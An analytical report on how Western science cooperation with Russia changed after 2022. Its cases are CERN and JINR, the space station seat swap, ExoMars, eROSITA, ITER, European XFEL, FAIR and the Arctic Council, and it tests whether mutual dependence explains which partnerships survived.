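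Most of the final 350 had taken part from Russia, and they lost their place in the experiments and their access to the data. Those who lived near CERN stood to lose their visas as well, unless they took a post at an institute in another country. About 90 took such posts in Europe or the United States. CERN and the experiments gave priority to people the machines could not easily run without and to people who could not safely return to Russia, some of whom had signed statements against its government.

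This option mostly helped established scientists. The roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. A Russian physicist with many years at CERN told T-invariant that about a hundred veterans like him would find jobs in Europe, but that young people in Russia had no prospects in cutting-edge experimental physics.

### What CERN had to replace

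Russia had been paying about 2.3 million Swiss francs ($2.7 million) a year, or 4.5 percent of the running costs of the LHC experiments. The hardware and work it had promised to supply instead of money were worth far more. Russian institutes had long contributed in this way. For one detector, a Russian team melted down more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet Navy's wartime stocks and machined the brass into parts.

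The lost contributions were meant for a major upgrade of the LHC that will increase the number of detectable events tenfold. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's research director, valued them at 50 million francs for the accelerator and the experiments, while AFP gave 40 million for the LHC upgrade. The figures may cover different parts of the work. Even the higher figure, spread over several years, is less than 4 percent of CERN's annual spending.

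CERN said in 2024 that it expected no delay from Russia's departure. According to the Russian state news site Vesti, it stopped the LHC in June 2026 for about four years of rebuilding and will restart it in about 2030. AFP had given 2029. Russia's departure is not the obvious cause of the later date. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records that the Council heard in June 2024, five months before Russia left, that technical problems had delayed the upgrades of two detectors.

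Nobody has quantified the loss of Russian expertise. Russian groups spent 2024 handing over their tasks to colleagues from other countries. Mnich felt that this had worked in most cases, but said there might be "exceptions where science will suffer".

### The case for ending cooperation and the case against

Supporters of the break mainly cited the conduct of the Russian institutes. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on the ATLAS detector for the French research agency CNRS, told Physics Today that these institutes "support the war and work on military and dual-use projects". A scientist in Kyiv told the journal Science that working with them made Russia's crimes look legitimate. Solidarity with Ukraine also mattered to governments. Many had already cut scientific ties with Russia at home, and voting to keep ties at CERN would have contradicted that policy.

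John Ellis, a theorist who worked at CERN for 38 years, opposed ending cooperation. "CERN was built as a force for peace. That has been thrown away," he said. The Science4Peace Forum, which also opposed it, argued that sanctions put no pressure on the Russian government and often hurt colleagues who had condemned the war. Hundreds of Russian physicists working with CERN had signed an anti-war letter. Ellis believed that most scientists would have preferred to continue, but he cited no poll, and Physics Today found opinion at CERN divided.

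The charge of double standards is difficult to answer. Rindler-Daller (2025), in *On CERN and Russia*, asks why CERN kept working with the United States during the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and with the Soviet Union after it intervened in Afghanistan. CERN had imposed sanctions only once before, on Yugoslavia in 1992, when it followed a UN Security Council resolution. Russia can veto such resolutions, so in 2022 the CERN Council relied on a General Assembly vote. But in 1980 the General Assembly had also deplored the intervention in Afghanistan, and CERN took no action. By 2022, the policy of its member states had changed. One CERN Council member, asked about keeping science out of politics, called the idea "a red herring" and pointed to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb.

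The opponents made two predictions. One, from the Science4Peace Forum, was that countries such as China would hesitate to put money and people into a project that might later exclude them. CERN has grown from 23 member states to 25 since the vote, according to CERN's *Science*, but the new members are European.

The other prediction was that physicists cut off from CERN might end up in military research. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who is close to Vladimir Putin and heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, called their return "a gift", though he had every reason to present a loss as a gain. A physicist at JINR told T-invariant that he knew dozens of colleagues who had left for Germany or the United States, and that others who found no good job in the West had gone into IT. His account suggests that Russia lost many of these physicists, but it is only one person's impression.

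### The exception for JINR

The Soviet Union and its allies founded JINR in 1956 as a counterpart to CERN. The two laboratories exchanged staff and equipment throughout the Cold War and became observers at each other's governing bodies in 2014 (*CERN-JINR reciprocal observers*, CERN Courier, 2015). Their cooperation agreement renews automatically every five years, and the first renewal date after the invasion was 27 January 2025.

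In March 2022 the Council imposed nearly the same restrictions on JINR as on Russia, including the loss of observer status. In its resolution on JINR of 16 June 2022, however, the Council did not say it intended to terminate the agreement. It noted that JINR was an intergovernmental organisation, though it received most of its money from Russia, and promised to review the agreement in good time.

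The review ended in two failed attempts to terminate the agreement. In March 2024, a motion fell short of two-thirds because Germany abstained, according to T-invariant's sources. In June, 13 of the 23 states voted to terminate, three fewer than needed. Swissinfo reported that many others abstained and that only Hungary clearly opposed the break. László Lengyel, a Hungarian education official on the Council, said his country simply wanted to continue a research collaboration that worked well.

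CERN defended the outcome by pointing out that JINR, like CERN, belongs to several countries. Hannes Jung, a German physicist who helped found the Science4Peace Forum, valued it as an open channel to Russia. Ukrainians objected strongly. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the Council and had represented it at JINR for more than two decades, called the agreement "a backdoor" for Russian spies and said that some research in Dubna had military uses. Hryn'ova pointed to public records showing that nearly 80 percent of JINR's budget and 93 percent of its employees come from Russia. She counted at least 78 JINR partner institutes under sanctions for obtaining goods for the Russian military. Putin strengthened her case by visiting Dubna a week before the June vote and afterwards praising the role of science and industry in national security.

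Some physicists had hoped that Russians could keep working at CERN by taking a nominal affiliation with JINR, as a neutral institution. Neither side allowed this on any significant scale. CERN's director-general, Gianotti (2024), confirmed in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* that the restrictions of March 2022 remained, so JINR could send nobody new and start no new joint projects. On the Russian side, Kovalchuk forbade staff of the Kurchatov Institute and its affiliates to take JINR posts for this purpose. He said that most of the Russian specialists at CERN worked for him.

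The remaining cooperation is small but useful to both laboratories. In November 2024, 180 JINR employees were working with CERN. JINR had delivered new parts for one of the large detectors and was helping to upgrade another, according to JINR's *Unity of strong science* (2024). In 2026, *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, on CERN's website, still described the same arrangement, with both JINR's participation and the restrictions continuing. JINR still depends on Moscow. In March 2026, a Russian deputy science minister promised it money and staff, and its member states began work on revising its charter, as JINR (2026) reported.

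### What the expiry date did

Letting the agreement expire gave people time to prepare. Russian groups at CERN had almost a year between the final vote and the end of cooperation, and two and a half years from the first statement of intent, whereas MIT ended its partnership with Skoltech the day after the invasion. Scientists used that time to find new posts, and experiment teams used it to transfer know-how. Normal cooperation did not continue in the meantime, since the ban on newcomers was already shrinking the Russian groups. The agreement still lapsed, because the war was continuing when it expired.

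The renewal clause made no difference to Russia's agreement, because 17 states wanted to end it and only 16 votes were necessary. It mattered more for JINR's agreement, which survived even though 13 of CERN's member states, a majority, had voted to end it. Had it been an ordinary fixed-term agreement, its defenders would have needed a vote to renew it and could have won at most 10 votes. JINR told its own member states that the Council had "decided to extend" the agreement, but it had renewed automatically because the Council had failed to stop it.

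The agreement now runs until January 2030. If the two-thirds rule still applies at the next notice deadline in mid-2029, opponents will need 17 of 25 votes.

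## The space station and ITER: joint machines that kept running

CERN could hand Russia's tasks to other physicists and find the missing parts elsewhere. The partners in the International Space Station (ISS) could not do this in 2022 because its Russian and American halves depended on each other every day. ITER, the fusion reactor in France, kept Russia as a full member because the other members cannot expel it. As of December 2026, Russia still takes part in both projects. Other joint machines stopped or lost their Russian partner soon after the invasion. Some were just as hard for one side to run alone, so mutual dependence alone cannot explain which projects survived.

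### How the two halves of the station depend on each other

The station orbits about 400 kilometres above the Earth, where a trace of air slows it down and makes it sink. Russian hardware provides most of the reboosts, the pushes that raise it again. Several times a year, a docked Progress cargo ship or the Russian module Zvezda fires its engines to lift the station. The same engines move it out of the path of debris.

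The American segment generates most of the station's electricity with its large solar arrays and passes some of it to the Russian segment, whose own panels are much smaller. It also does most of the attitude control (keeping the station pointed in the right direction), using four heavy spinning wheels called control moment gyroscopes. These run on electricity alone but can absorb only a limited amount of twisting force. When they reach that limit, Russian thrusters have to fire to reset them, so the American segment's attitude control also depends on Russian fuel.

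Neither half of the station could have operated alone for long. The Russian segment would have lost much of its power, and the American segment would have lost its main means of staying in orbit. The United States also owns Zarya, the station's oldest module, which is part of the Russian segment. A Russian company built it, and NASA paid for it.

Leaving quickly would also have been dangerous. The station weighs more than 400 tonnes, and if nobody controlled its descent, large pieces could hit populated areas. A slow exit was legally simple, since the 1998 agreement between the partner governments lets any of them withdraw with a year's notice, but Russia never gave notice.

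NASA had few substitutes for the Russian engines in 2022. An American cargo ship, Cygnus, raised the station's orbit on a regular mission for the first time that June, and SpaceX's Dragon capsule first did so in November 2024. These ships made NASA less dependent on Russia, but they could not take over everything the Russian thrusters did. Russia had no other station for its cosmonauts, and the one it planned was years away.

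### From threats in 2022 to an agreement through 2030

On the day of the invasion, President Joe Biden announced sanctions that he said would degrade Russia's aerospace industry, including its space programme. In response, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked on social media who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. In March he stopped deliveries of Russian rocket engines to American companies. In early April he said that normal relations on the station would be possible only if the West lifted its sanctions, and that Roscosmos would propose a date for ending cooperation.

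Work on the station continued throughout. On 30 March a Russian Soyuz capsule brought home NASA's Mark Vande Hei and two cosmonauts, as planned. Relations worsened in July, when Roscosmos published a picture of cosmonauts on the station holding the flags of the Russian-backed separatist territories in Luhansk and Donetsk, and NASA publicly rebuked it. On 15 July Vladimir Putin removed Rogozin, and NASA and Roscosmos announced a seat swap, under which each flies the other's crew to the station without payment. Less than two weeks later, Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia would leave the station "after 2024", which set no specific date. The swap went ahead. NASA's Frank Rubio flew on a Soyuz in September, and in October Anna Kikina became the first Russian to fly on SpaceX's Crew Dragon.

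The swap is insurance against a capsule having to leave early. At least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to run the two segments, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026), a report by the news site SpacePolicyOnline. Crews normally go home in the capsule that brought them. If Americans flew only on American capsules, an early departure could leave the American segment without a trained operator. The Russian segment would face the same risk if Russians flew only on the Soyuz.

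Rubio's flight showed how much the partners needed each other's help. In December 2022 his Soyuz, docked at the station, leaked its coolant into space. Engineers feared that the cabin would become too hot for three people on the way down. NASA and SpaceX moved Rubio's custom-fitted seat liner to a Crew Dragon so that he could escape in an emergency. The Soyuz cabin would also have stayed cooler with only the two cosmonauts aboard. Roscosmos launched an empty replacement on 24 February 2023, the first anniversary of the invasion. The three men landed that September, after 371 days in space instead of about six months.

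In April 2023 Russia committed to the station through 2028, so in practice "after 2024" meant after 2028 at the earliest. The two agencies extended the seat swap again in 2025. Dmitry Bakanov, who had taken over Roscosmos that year, travelled to Florida for a launch and met NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy.

Both countries needed the arrangement the following winter. In November 2025 the Soyuz launch that carried NASA's Chris Williams damaged the only pad Russia was using for crewed flights. In January 2026 NASA brought a four-person crew home early because one of them had a medical problem. That left Williams, who was there only because of the swap, as the one American aboard, with two Russians. The next American capsule, in February, also carried a cosmonaut, Andrey Fedyaev, which let Russia send someone up while it dealt with the damaged pad.

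In July 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, attended a launch at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, the first head of NASA to do so since 2018. He and Bakanov agreed to keep running the station and continue the seat swap through 2030. Russia was the last partner to accept that date, which Biden had announced in 2021. Europe and Japan had agreed to it in 2022 and Canada in 2023.

The agreement is less formal than the headlines suggest. The two sides signed no documents, according to the Russian military television channel Zvezda's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026). NASA issued no statement at the time but confirmed Bakanov's account to SpacePolicyOnline. In early August, RIA Novosti's *НАСА планирует продлить соглашение о перекрестных полетах с "Роскосмосом"* (2026) still described NASA as planning to extend the swap.

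The station's age may be a greater threat to it than politics. Air has leaked for years from a tunnel at the end of the Russian segment. NASA told Congress in March 2026 that the leaks had stopped, but they came back. In June, five of the seven people aboard sheltered in a Crew Dragon while the other two prepared for major repairs. Roscosmos eventually chose to apply more sealant instead. The two agencies disagree about how serious the leaks are, but they still run the station together.

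### A trade without payments

After the last space shuttle flew in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on the Soyuz, and it paid about $90 million for one in 2020. Buying a seat after the invasion would have been much harder, because NASA would have needed a bank that could legally send money to a Russian state corporation whose factories also build nuclear missiles. An American law meant to stop Russia from arming Iran had also long restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station, so Congress had to keep granting exceptions.

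Swapping seats avoids most of these difficulties. Neither side pays the other, so they don't need a bank, an exception to allow a payment, or an agreed price. American politicians also don't have to defend sending tens of millions of dollars to Roscosmos during the war.

Barter does not get around every sanction, though. Crews still train in each other's countries and exchange technical data, and export controls can cover both. When the United States tightened its export rules in February 2022, it let officials consider licences for government space cooperation case by case. The swap therefore depends on a legal exception as well as on the absence of payments. It also works only because each side can offer almost exactly what the other needs. NASA could not make the same trade with China, because US law bars it from most bilateral work with the country, even when no money is involved.

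### The space projects that ended

The European Space Agency (ESA) stayed on the station with Russia but left ExoMars, its largest joint project with Roscosmos. The two agencies had planned to send a rover, Rosalind Franklin, to Mars in September 2022. ESA had built the rover, and a European spacecraft was to carry it to Mars. Russia was supplying the rocket, the landing platform, and small radioactive heaters to keep the rover warm.

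ESA and Roscosmos needed each other to fly their joint Mars mission, but ESA's member states unanimously suspended it on 17 March 2022 and ended the cooperation in July. Rogozin, the head of Roscosmos, retaliated by ordering the Russian crew on the space station to stop working with a European robotic arm. He lost his job within days, and the two agencies still worked together on the station that month. On 21 July, the cosmonaut Oleg Artemyev and the Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti went on a spacewalk together to prepare the arm for use.

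The break delayed ESA's Mars rover by at least six years, and ESA now plans to launch it in 2028. ESA's member governments agreed to pay for a new landing platform, which Airbus is building in Britain, and in 2024 NASA agreed to provide the launch, the heaters and the landing engines. Russia kept its landing platform but lost the spacecraft that would have taken it to Mars and the rover carrying two Russian instruments. An earlier ExoMars spacecraft, which had been orbiting Mars since 2016, kept using its two Russian instruments after the break.

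Russia itself also ended one form of space cooperation in the first days of the war, when Roscosmos withdrew its staff from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana, where Soyuz rockets had been launching European satellites. In this case, ESA could buy a substitute. It moved its Euclid space telescope to a SpaceX rocket, which launched it in July 2023.

eROSITA, the German telescope on the Spektr-RG observatory, depended on Russia even more directly. The Russian spacecraft powered it, pointed it and sent its data to Earth. The Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics, which had built eROSITA, put it into safe mode on 26 February 2022. By then, the telescope had finished four of its eight planned all-sky X-ray surveys.

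Russia continued the mission with the spacecraft's other X-ray telescope, the Russian ART-XC, but lost the use of eROSITA, the more sensitive instrument, and the German team that knew how to operate it. Rogozin said in June 2022 that Russia would restart eROSITA alone. Russian astronomers objected that this could damage the telescope, and it stayed off. The German team lost half of its planned surveys but kept its share of the data already collected. In January 2024 it published a catalogue of about 900,000 X-ray sources from the first survey.

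ESA's governments and the German institute chose to stop this work, though EU law did not require it. The EU bans public contracts with Russian suppliers, but national authorities may permit contracts for "intergovernmental cooperation in space programmes", according to guidance from Spain's Ministry of Finance.

### ITER: a treaty with no way to expel a member

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, can work as a source of energy. Its core is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets keep gas heated to about 150 million degrees from touching the walls. Russia has belonged to the project from the start, because ITER grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. An EU official put the total budget at €35–40 billion, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022). The EU pays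 about half. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States each contribute about 9.1 percent.

ITER's founding treaty, which accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), has rules for joining, leaving and closing the project, but none for expelling a member. The seven parties can end the treaty early only if all of them agree. Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, cannot withdraw because it is the host. Any other party may withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost. The parties could amend the treaty to allow expulsion, but all of them, including Russia, would have to ratify the change.

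Russia can also veto important decisions, because ITER's governing council must be unanimous to set the total budget, change how members share the costs, or appoint the director-general. Director-general Bernard Bigot died in May 2022, less than three months after the invasion. That September the council chose Pietro Barabaschi to succeed him, which required Russia and the Western members to agree.

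### Parts instead of money

Most members contribute mainly in kind, supplying parts and work instead of money. Several members share the production of some components. China makes 7.5 percent of the superconducting cable for one set of magnets and 65.2 percent for another, according to ITER (2025), so the project does not depend on China alone for either. But China also makes all of the magnet supports and feeders, the lines that bring power and coolant to the magnets. If the only member making such a part left, the others would have to set up production from scratch.

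Russia supplies both kinds of component. It was one of several producers of superconducting cable, and set up a factory in Glazov to make it. It also makes switches, heavy electrical conductors and resistors that protect the magnets by absorbing their energy, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, a Turkish summary of a Euronews report. In TASS's *West unable to exclude Russia from ITER project*, Leonid Khimchenko, deputy director of the Russian agency that manages the country's part in ITER, called Russia's contribution practically indispensable. He had an interest in saying so, but the most visible Russian part gives his claim some support.

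That part is a ring-shaped magnet at the top of the machine, nine metres across and weighing 200 tonnes. Russia was due to ship it from St Petersburg in the spring of 2022. By then the EU had closed its ports to Russian ships, and the project struggled to find another vessel. The magnet finally left on 1 November, as AFP reported in *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project* (2022). Deliveries of electrical equipment by land continued, with delays of a few weeks.

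That autumn, the EU's auditors warned that Russia's role risked further delays and higher costs. ITER's spokesman replied that workers would not install the magnet for several years, so its late arrival would not slow the project as a whole, Science|Business reported. In 2024 ITER did postpone its experiments by about nine years, but mainly because of faulty welds, corroded cooling pipes and the pandemic.

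Russia was probably not the only country able to make such a magnet. Europe was responsible for the other five rings. It made four of them at the ITER site, and a Chinese institute made the fifth under contract. The partners could probably have replaced the Russian one, but doing so would have taken more money and several years. The parts gave Russia leverage mainly because replacing them would be slow.

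### The sanctions exemption

The EU exempted ITER from its sanctions on Russia. Science|Business called this an "explicit carve-out", and Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war* also described ITER as exempt. More general provisions in the June 2023 version of the EU sanctions regulation (European Union, 2023) ban engineering and technical services for Russian organisations but let national authorities permit them for civil nuclear cooperation, "in particular in the field of research and development". An engineering firm working with a Russian supplier may therefore still need its government's approval.

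In-kind contributions also made the sanctions easier to manage, for much the same reason as the seat swap did. Russia could meet most of its obligations by delivering equipment, and in return it kept its access to the machine and its results. It also owes ITER some money. The exemption did not cover ships or ports, so a magnet that Russia was allowed to deliver spent months waiting for transport.

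Fusion research outside ITER did not get the same protection. EUROfusion, the consortium of European fusion laboratories, applied sanctions to organisations in Russia and Belarus, according to a notice published alongside its *Remembering ITER's Bernard Bigot*. EUROfusion worked on the same subject as ITER, with many of the same scientists, but it had no treaty with Russia and was not waiting for a Russian magnet.

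### The dilemma of September 2026

ITER has drawn closer to Russian science since then. On a visit to Russia in October 2024, Barabaschi admitted that the project faced a "rough sea" but compared it to a marathon in which "you have to keep going", according to AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024). He returned in June 2026 to sign an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute on joint research, exchange of scientific information and the training of young scientists (ITER, 2026). The institute also made him an honorary doctor. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who had welcomed the return of Russian physicists from CERN, signed for the institute. In July, Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, visited the site in France with a large delegation, according to *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026).

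The EU cannot expel Russia from ITER, but the treaty did not require this new agreement. ITER chose to start joint doctoral supervision with a Russian state institute in the fifth year of the war, while most Western universities were still refusing similar agreements.

Some members of the European Parliament want the EU to reduce its dependence on Russia. In May 2025 three members from the parliament's largest, centre-right group asked the European Commission what it planned to do about Russia's role in ITER. According to the campaign group Leave Russia, they pointed out that the Commission's plan to give up Russian nuclear energy was "silent on fusion energy". Teodorescu Måwe (2025), a Swedish member of the centre-right group, conceded in *Russia’s involvement in ITER* that excluding one party was impossible in practice without endangering the whole project. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy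 commissioner, confirmed that an ITER member can leave only by its own choice.

The issue returned in September 2026, when Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) described a dilemma in Brussels over its reliance on Russian expertise and technology. Fusion had become more important to EU policy. ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe* reports that Jørgensen visited the site two days before the Euronews report and called fusion "a key strategic technology". He added that the Commission was writing a fusion strategy and wanted the EU to be the first to commercialise it. But the treaty requires ITER to treat all its members equally when it shares information and intellectual property, so Russia is entitled to learn whatever the EU learns from the machine, although the EU pays half the cost.

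*The unpeaceful atom* (2026), published by Ukraine's European Pravda, accepts that CERN and ITER have different legal rules, but argues that CERN's break with Russia proves governments can end cooperation in big science if they want to. This is a fair reply to the view that such projects are above politics. It does not solve the legal problem, because CERN's member states were voting on an agreement with a non-member, while Russia is a full member of ITER.

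Western members could still restrict Russia's role without expelling it by withholding some equipment and technology, because the treaty does not require any member to make transfers that breach its own export controls. But Russia could respond by blocking the budget or withholding its remaining parts. Either response would also harm China and India, which have not joined the sanctions.

### European XFEL and FAIR: members in name

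Two facilities in Germany suggest what such a restriction might look like. The European XFEL, near Hamburg, produces very short X-ray flashes that let scientists observe molecules in motion. Russia paid about a quarter of the construction cost, more than any country except Germany. FAIR, under construction in Darmstadt, is a particle accelerator for studying matter like that in stars and the early universe. Russia had promised about a sixth of FAIR's original budget, again the second-largest share.

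Both are companies under German law, with research bodies from the member countries as shareholders. The German research ministry had exempted both from its freeze because they rest on international treaties, but both still suspended their work with Russian institutions. Researchers at Russian institutes could no longer run experiments at the XFEL, even though Russia had helped pay for it. The suspensions did not take away Russia's shares in either company.

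The XFEL lost little by breaking with Russia. It had been running since 2017, and Russia had already paid for its part of the construction. The other members lost Russian contributions to the running costs and the work of Russian scientists, but the machine could produce X-ray flashes without either.

FAIR lost more because it was still under construction. The Budker Institute in Novosibirsk was responsible for one of its storage rings and many other components. FAIR had to find other suppliers or postpone parts of the project. The loss of Russian contributions added to costs that were already rising, and the partners settled for a smaller first stage, with Germany providing several hundred million euros more for it. FAIR depended on Russian in-kind contributions much as ITER did, but it still stopped working with Russia.

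### Testing the dependence explanation

The six cases do not fit the explanation that mutual dependence preserved cooperation. If it had, the projects that neither side could run alone should have survived and the others should have ended.

| Project | Could the West continue without Russia? | Could work stop safely? | Legal position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | Not in 2022 | No, with a crew aboard | Any partner may leave with a year's notice | Continues, planned through 2030 |
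| ExoMars rover | Only after a long delay | Yes | ESA's members could end the cooperation | Ended in 2022 |
| eROSITA | No | Yes | Germany could switch off its own telescope | Off since February 2022 |
| ITER | Probably, with delay and higher costs | Yes | No expulsion, and the host cannot leave | Continues with Russia as a full member |
| European XFEL | Yes | Not necessary | Treaty and company shares | Russia frozen out, shares kept |
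| FAIR | Yes, with delay and higher costs | Not necessary | Treaty and company shares | Russia frozen out, shares kept |

ExoMars and eROSITA are the clearest evidence against the explanation that mutual dependence protected cooperation. Each depended heavily on both sides, and each stopped within a month of the invasion. ESA could put its rover in storage, and the German institute could leave its telescope in safe mode. Both lost years of science, but nobody was in danger and neither machine was destroyed. The partners could not shut down the space station in the same way with seven people aboard. The immediate danger of a sudden break probably did more to protect cooperation on the station in 2022 than the dependence itself.

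Both governments extended their cooperation twice because each wanted to keep a station and had no other. The commercial stations that NASA hopes to use next were not ready, and Russia would have had nowhere to send its cosmonauts. Crew safety does not fully explain the extensions, since an orderly withdrawal, with a year's notice and a plan to bring the station down safely, would also have protected the crew. By 2026 NASA was better able to raise the station's orbit without Russia and depended on Russia less than it had in 2022, but it still agreed to four more years.

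Having a substitute for Russia's contribution made a break easier but was not essential. ESA could buy another rocket for Euclid and did so quickly. It had no replacement for the Russian landing platform, but it ended the ExoMars partnership anyway because its governments preferred a long delay to continuing with Russia. Cooperation on ITER continued even though Europe could probably have replaced Russia's magnet.

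A treaty alone protected Russia's membership better than it protected joint work. At the XFEL and FAIR, Russia kept its shares but lost the cooperation they were supposed to bring. ITER's treaty was harder to get around because Russia could block decisions that the others needed. Russia's opponents also controlled the XFEL and FAIR, since Germany hosts both and pays most of their costs, while at ITER they needed the agreement of China and India as well as Russia.

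Both ITER's treaty and its need for parts Russia had not yet delivered protected Russia's position in 2022, so their effects are hard to separate. Russia's large magnet reached the site in early 2023. If Russia's place had depended on that delivery alone, it should have weakened afterwards, but ITER has since signed a new agreement with Russia's main nuclear research centre. This suggests that the treaty matters more, though not conclusively, because Russia still had other components to supply.

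The protection is also temporary in both surviving projects. The partners plan to bring the station down after 2030, and neither NASA nor Roscosmos has committed to a joint successor. ITER's treaty came into force in October 2007 and runs for 35 years, with the last five normally reserved for shutting the machine down. Under the current schedule, full fusion experiments will not begin until 2039, after the shutdown phase should have started, so the members will probably have to extend the treaty to run them as planned. No member can now be forced to leave, but any extension needs their unanimous agreement by October 2036.

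## The Arctic Council: a pause and a partial return

Unlike ITER, where a treaty protects Russia's place, the Arctic Council has no founding treaty, little money and no shared machine. Its seven Western members still could not remove Russia, because the Council decides everything by consensus, so in March 2022 they stopped attending its meetings. Their experts have since resumed work with Russian colleagues, but only online, and their ministers and senior officials still do not meet Russia's.

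### What the Council does

Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States founded the Arctic Council by signing the Ottawa Declaration on 19 September 1996. Greenland's prime minister signed for the Kingdom of Denmark (Ophaug 2026, *Greenland reflects on 30 years shaping Arctic cooperation*). Six Indigenous organisations take part as Permanent Participants. They have no vote, but the states must consult them before deciding. The Council can take up any common Arctic issue except military security, so its members had no reason to debate the war in Ukraine there.

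Before 2022 the Council worked on three levels. Foreign ministers met every two years, when the chair passed to the next country. Senior Arctic Officials, the diplomats who ran the Council in between, met two or three times a year. Experts did most of the work in six working groups, which cover pollution, environmental monitoring, wildlife, the sea, emergencies and sustainable development.

The eight states also used the Council to negotiate three binding agreements, on search and rescue, oil spills and scientific cooperation. They signed the last in 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea. In Ophaug's *Can the Arctic Council bring East and West together again?* (2026), David Balton, who used to lead the American delegation, points out that the United States and Russia led the work on all three while at odds over other things.

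### The pause of March 2022

Russia held the Arctic Council's rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine. On 3 March 2022 the seven other member states jointly announced that they were pausing participation and would look for ways to continue the Council's work. Balton and Haig's *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* (Belfer Center, 2026) traces what followed, drawing partly on conversations with people inside the Council. Balton advised President Biden on Arctic affairs, and he and Haig want the West to allow more contact with Russian experts.

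The seven governments suspended their participation but did not leave the Council, and they could return whenever they chose. The Council took no decision against Russia. Russia kept the chair, but no other state would attend its meetings.

In June the seven restarted the projects that did not directly involve Russia, about 60 percent of the total. They did not need Russia's agreement, because all eight states had approved these projects in 2021. The percentage overstates the recovery, because teams found it hard to communicate under the new restrictions and a study of the whole Arctic loses much of its value without the region's largest country. The seven also could not start anything new in the Council's name without Russia's consent, and the Council announced no new projects for more than three years.

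### How Norway brought the experts back

Norway took over the chair in May 2023. Ministers normally mark the handover in person, but this time lower-ranking officials met online. Norwegian diplomats had prepared the handover in confidential talks with Moscow. If it had failed, Russia could have left the Council. In September 2023 Russia left a similar forum for northern Europe, the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, after complaining that Finland would not confirm Russia's turn as chair.

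Norway then reopened contact in two small steps. In September 2023, after negotiating separately with the governments, it issued guidelines that let the working groups resume activity in writing, so Western experts could deal with Russian ones without meeting them. From early 2024 the working groups could hold regular meetings again, but only by video, with experts from all eight states and the Permanent Participants. These meetings were the first direct exchanges in two years.

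Balton and Haig credit Norway's long experience of dealing with Russia. The two countries share a border and fishing grounds, and they kept up practical relations throughout the Cold War. Norway also asked for very little at each step. The seat swap spared NASA from paying Roscosmos, and Norway's guidelines spared Western officials from being pictured around a table with Russian officials, which their governments would have found hardest to defend.

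The same concern explains why experts returned before politicians. A ministerial meeting in 2023 would have given Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, a public platform while the West was trying to isolate his government, whereas a video call between oil spill specialists would not. The experts also had a more urgent reason to meet, because without Russia they could finish old projects but could not get new ones approved. They were already familiar with online meetings, which the Council had used during the Covid pandemic.

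### Denmark's chairship and the position in 2026

The Kingdom of Denmark took the chair in May 2025, and Greenland's foreign minister, Múte Bourup Egede, now holds it on the kingdom's behalf. At the handover the Council approved work plans for 2025 to 2027 with 41 projects, the first new ones since the invasion. Russia and the United States both had to agree to them. By then the United States was also causing difficulties, as the Trump administration objected to any direct mention of "climate change" in the closing document and Trump was saying that the United States should acquire Greenland.

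Russia has repeatedly hinted that it might leave. Lavrov warned in 2023 that Russia's commitment was not guaranteed, and Moscow says it will stay only while it finds the Council "constructive". It has stopped paying its modest share of the secretariat's costs. In 2025 it blocked a Dutch proposal, supported by other members, for a workshop on search and rescue. But Russia has kept working inside the Council, and in early 2026 a Russian official was chairing the working group on the marine environment.

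Vladislav Maslennikov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's department for European issues, said in September 2026 that Russia was not trying to create a replacement for the Council "at this stage", according to Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026). Russia has warned for more than four years that it might leave but has not done so, and the threat looks more like a way to press for a full resumption of the Council's work than a plan.

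The Western members have not agreed to resume the Council's full work. Later that month Maslennikov told RIA Novosti that political dialogue was still broken off, the Senior Arctic Officials were not meeting and the working groups met only remotely. He has an interest in blaming the West, but his description matches what Balton and Haig had reported in February. In October the ministry again called for the Council's full work to resume, RIA Novosti reported. On 5 December Irina Strelnikova, an Arctic specialist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, told Sputnik that substantive dialogue was almost impossible to restart in the near future. She said this was not Russia's fault, but she also said that Russia's new Arctic strategy emphasizes security more.

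### What online meetings prevent

The Council's members span so many time zones that a video meeting can last only a few hours before it is night for someone. Internet connections in remote northern communities are poor, so calls freeze or lag, which is a particular problem for Indigenous representatives who join from there. Observers, the non-Arctic states and organisations that used to contribute actively at working-group meetings, can do very little online.

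Balton and Haig think the loss of informal contact has probably mattered most. Participants used to think up projects between sessions, including some that joined two working groups, and got to know the people they would later have to rely on. Working-group officials report that progress is now uneven and often slow.

The absence of senior officials makes this worse, because nobody above the working groups regularly directs or checks their work. Officials from the seven Western states still meet at conferences in Reykjavik and Tromsø, but they cannot make formal decisions there. Without ministers, the Council is also less likely to attempt anything as ambitious as its 2004 assessment of the warming Arctic, which drew worldwide attention.

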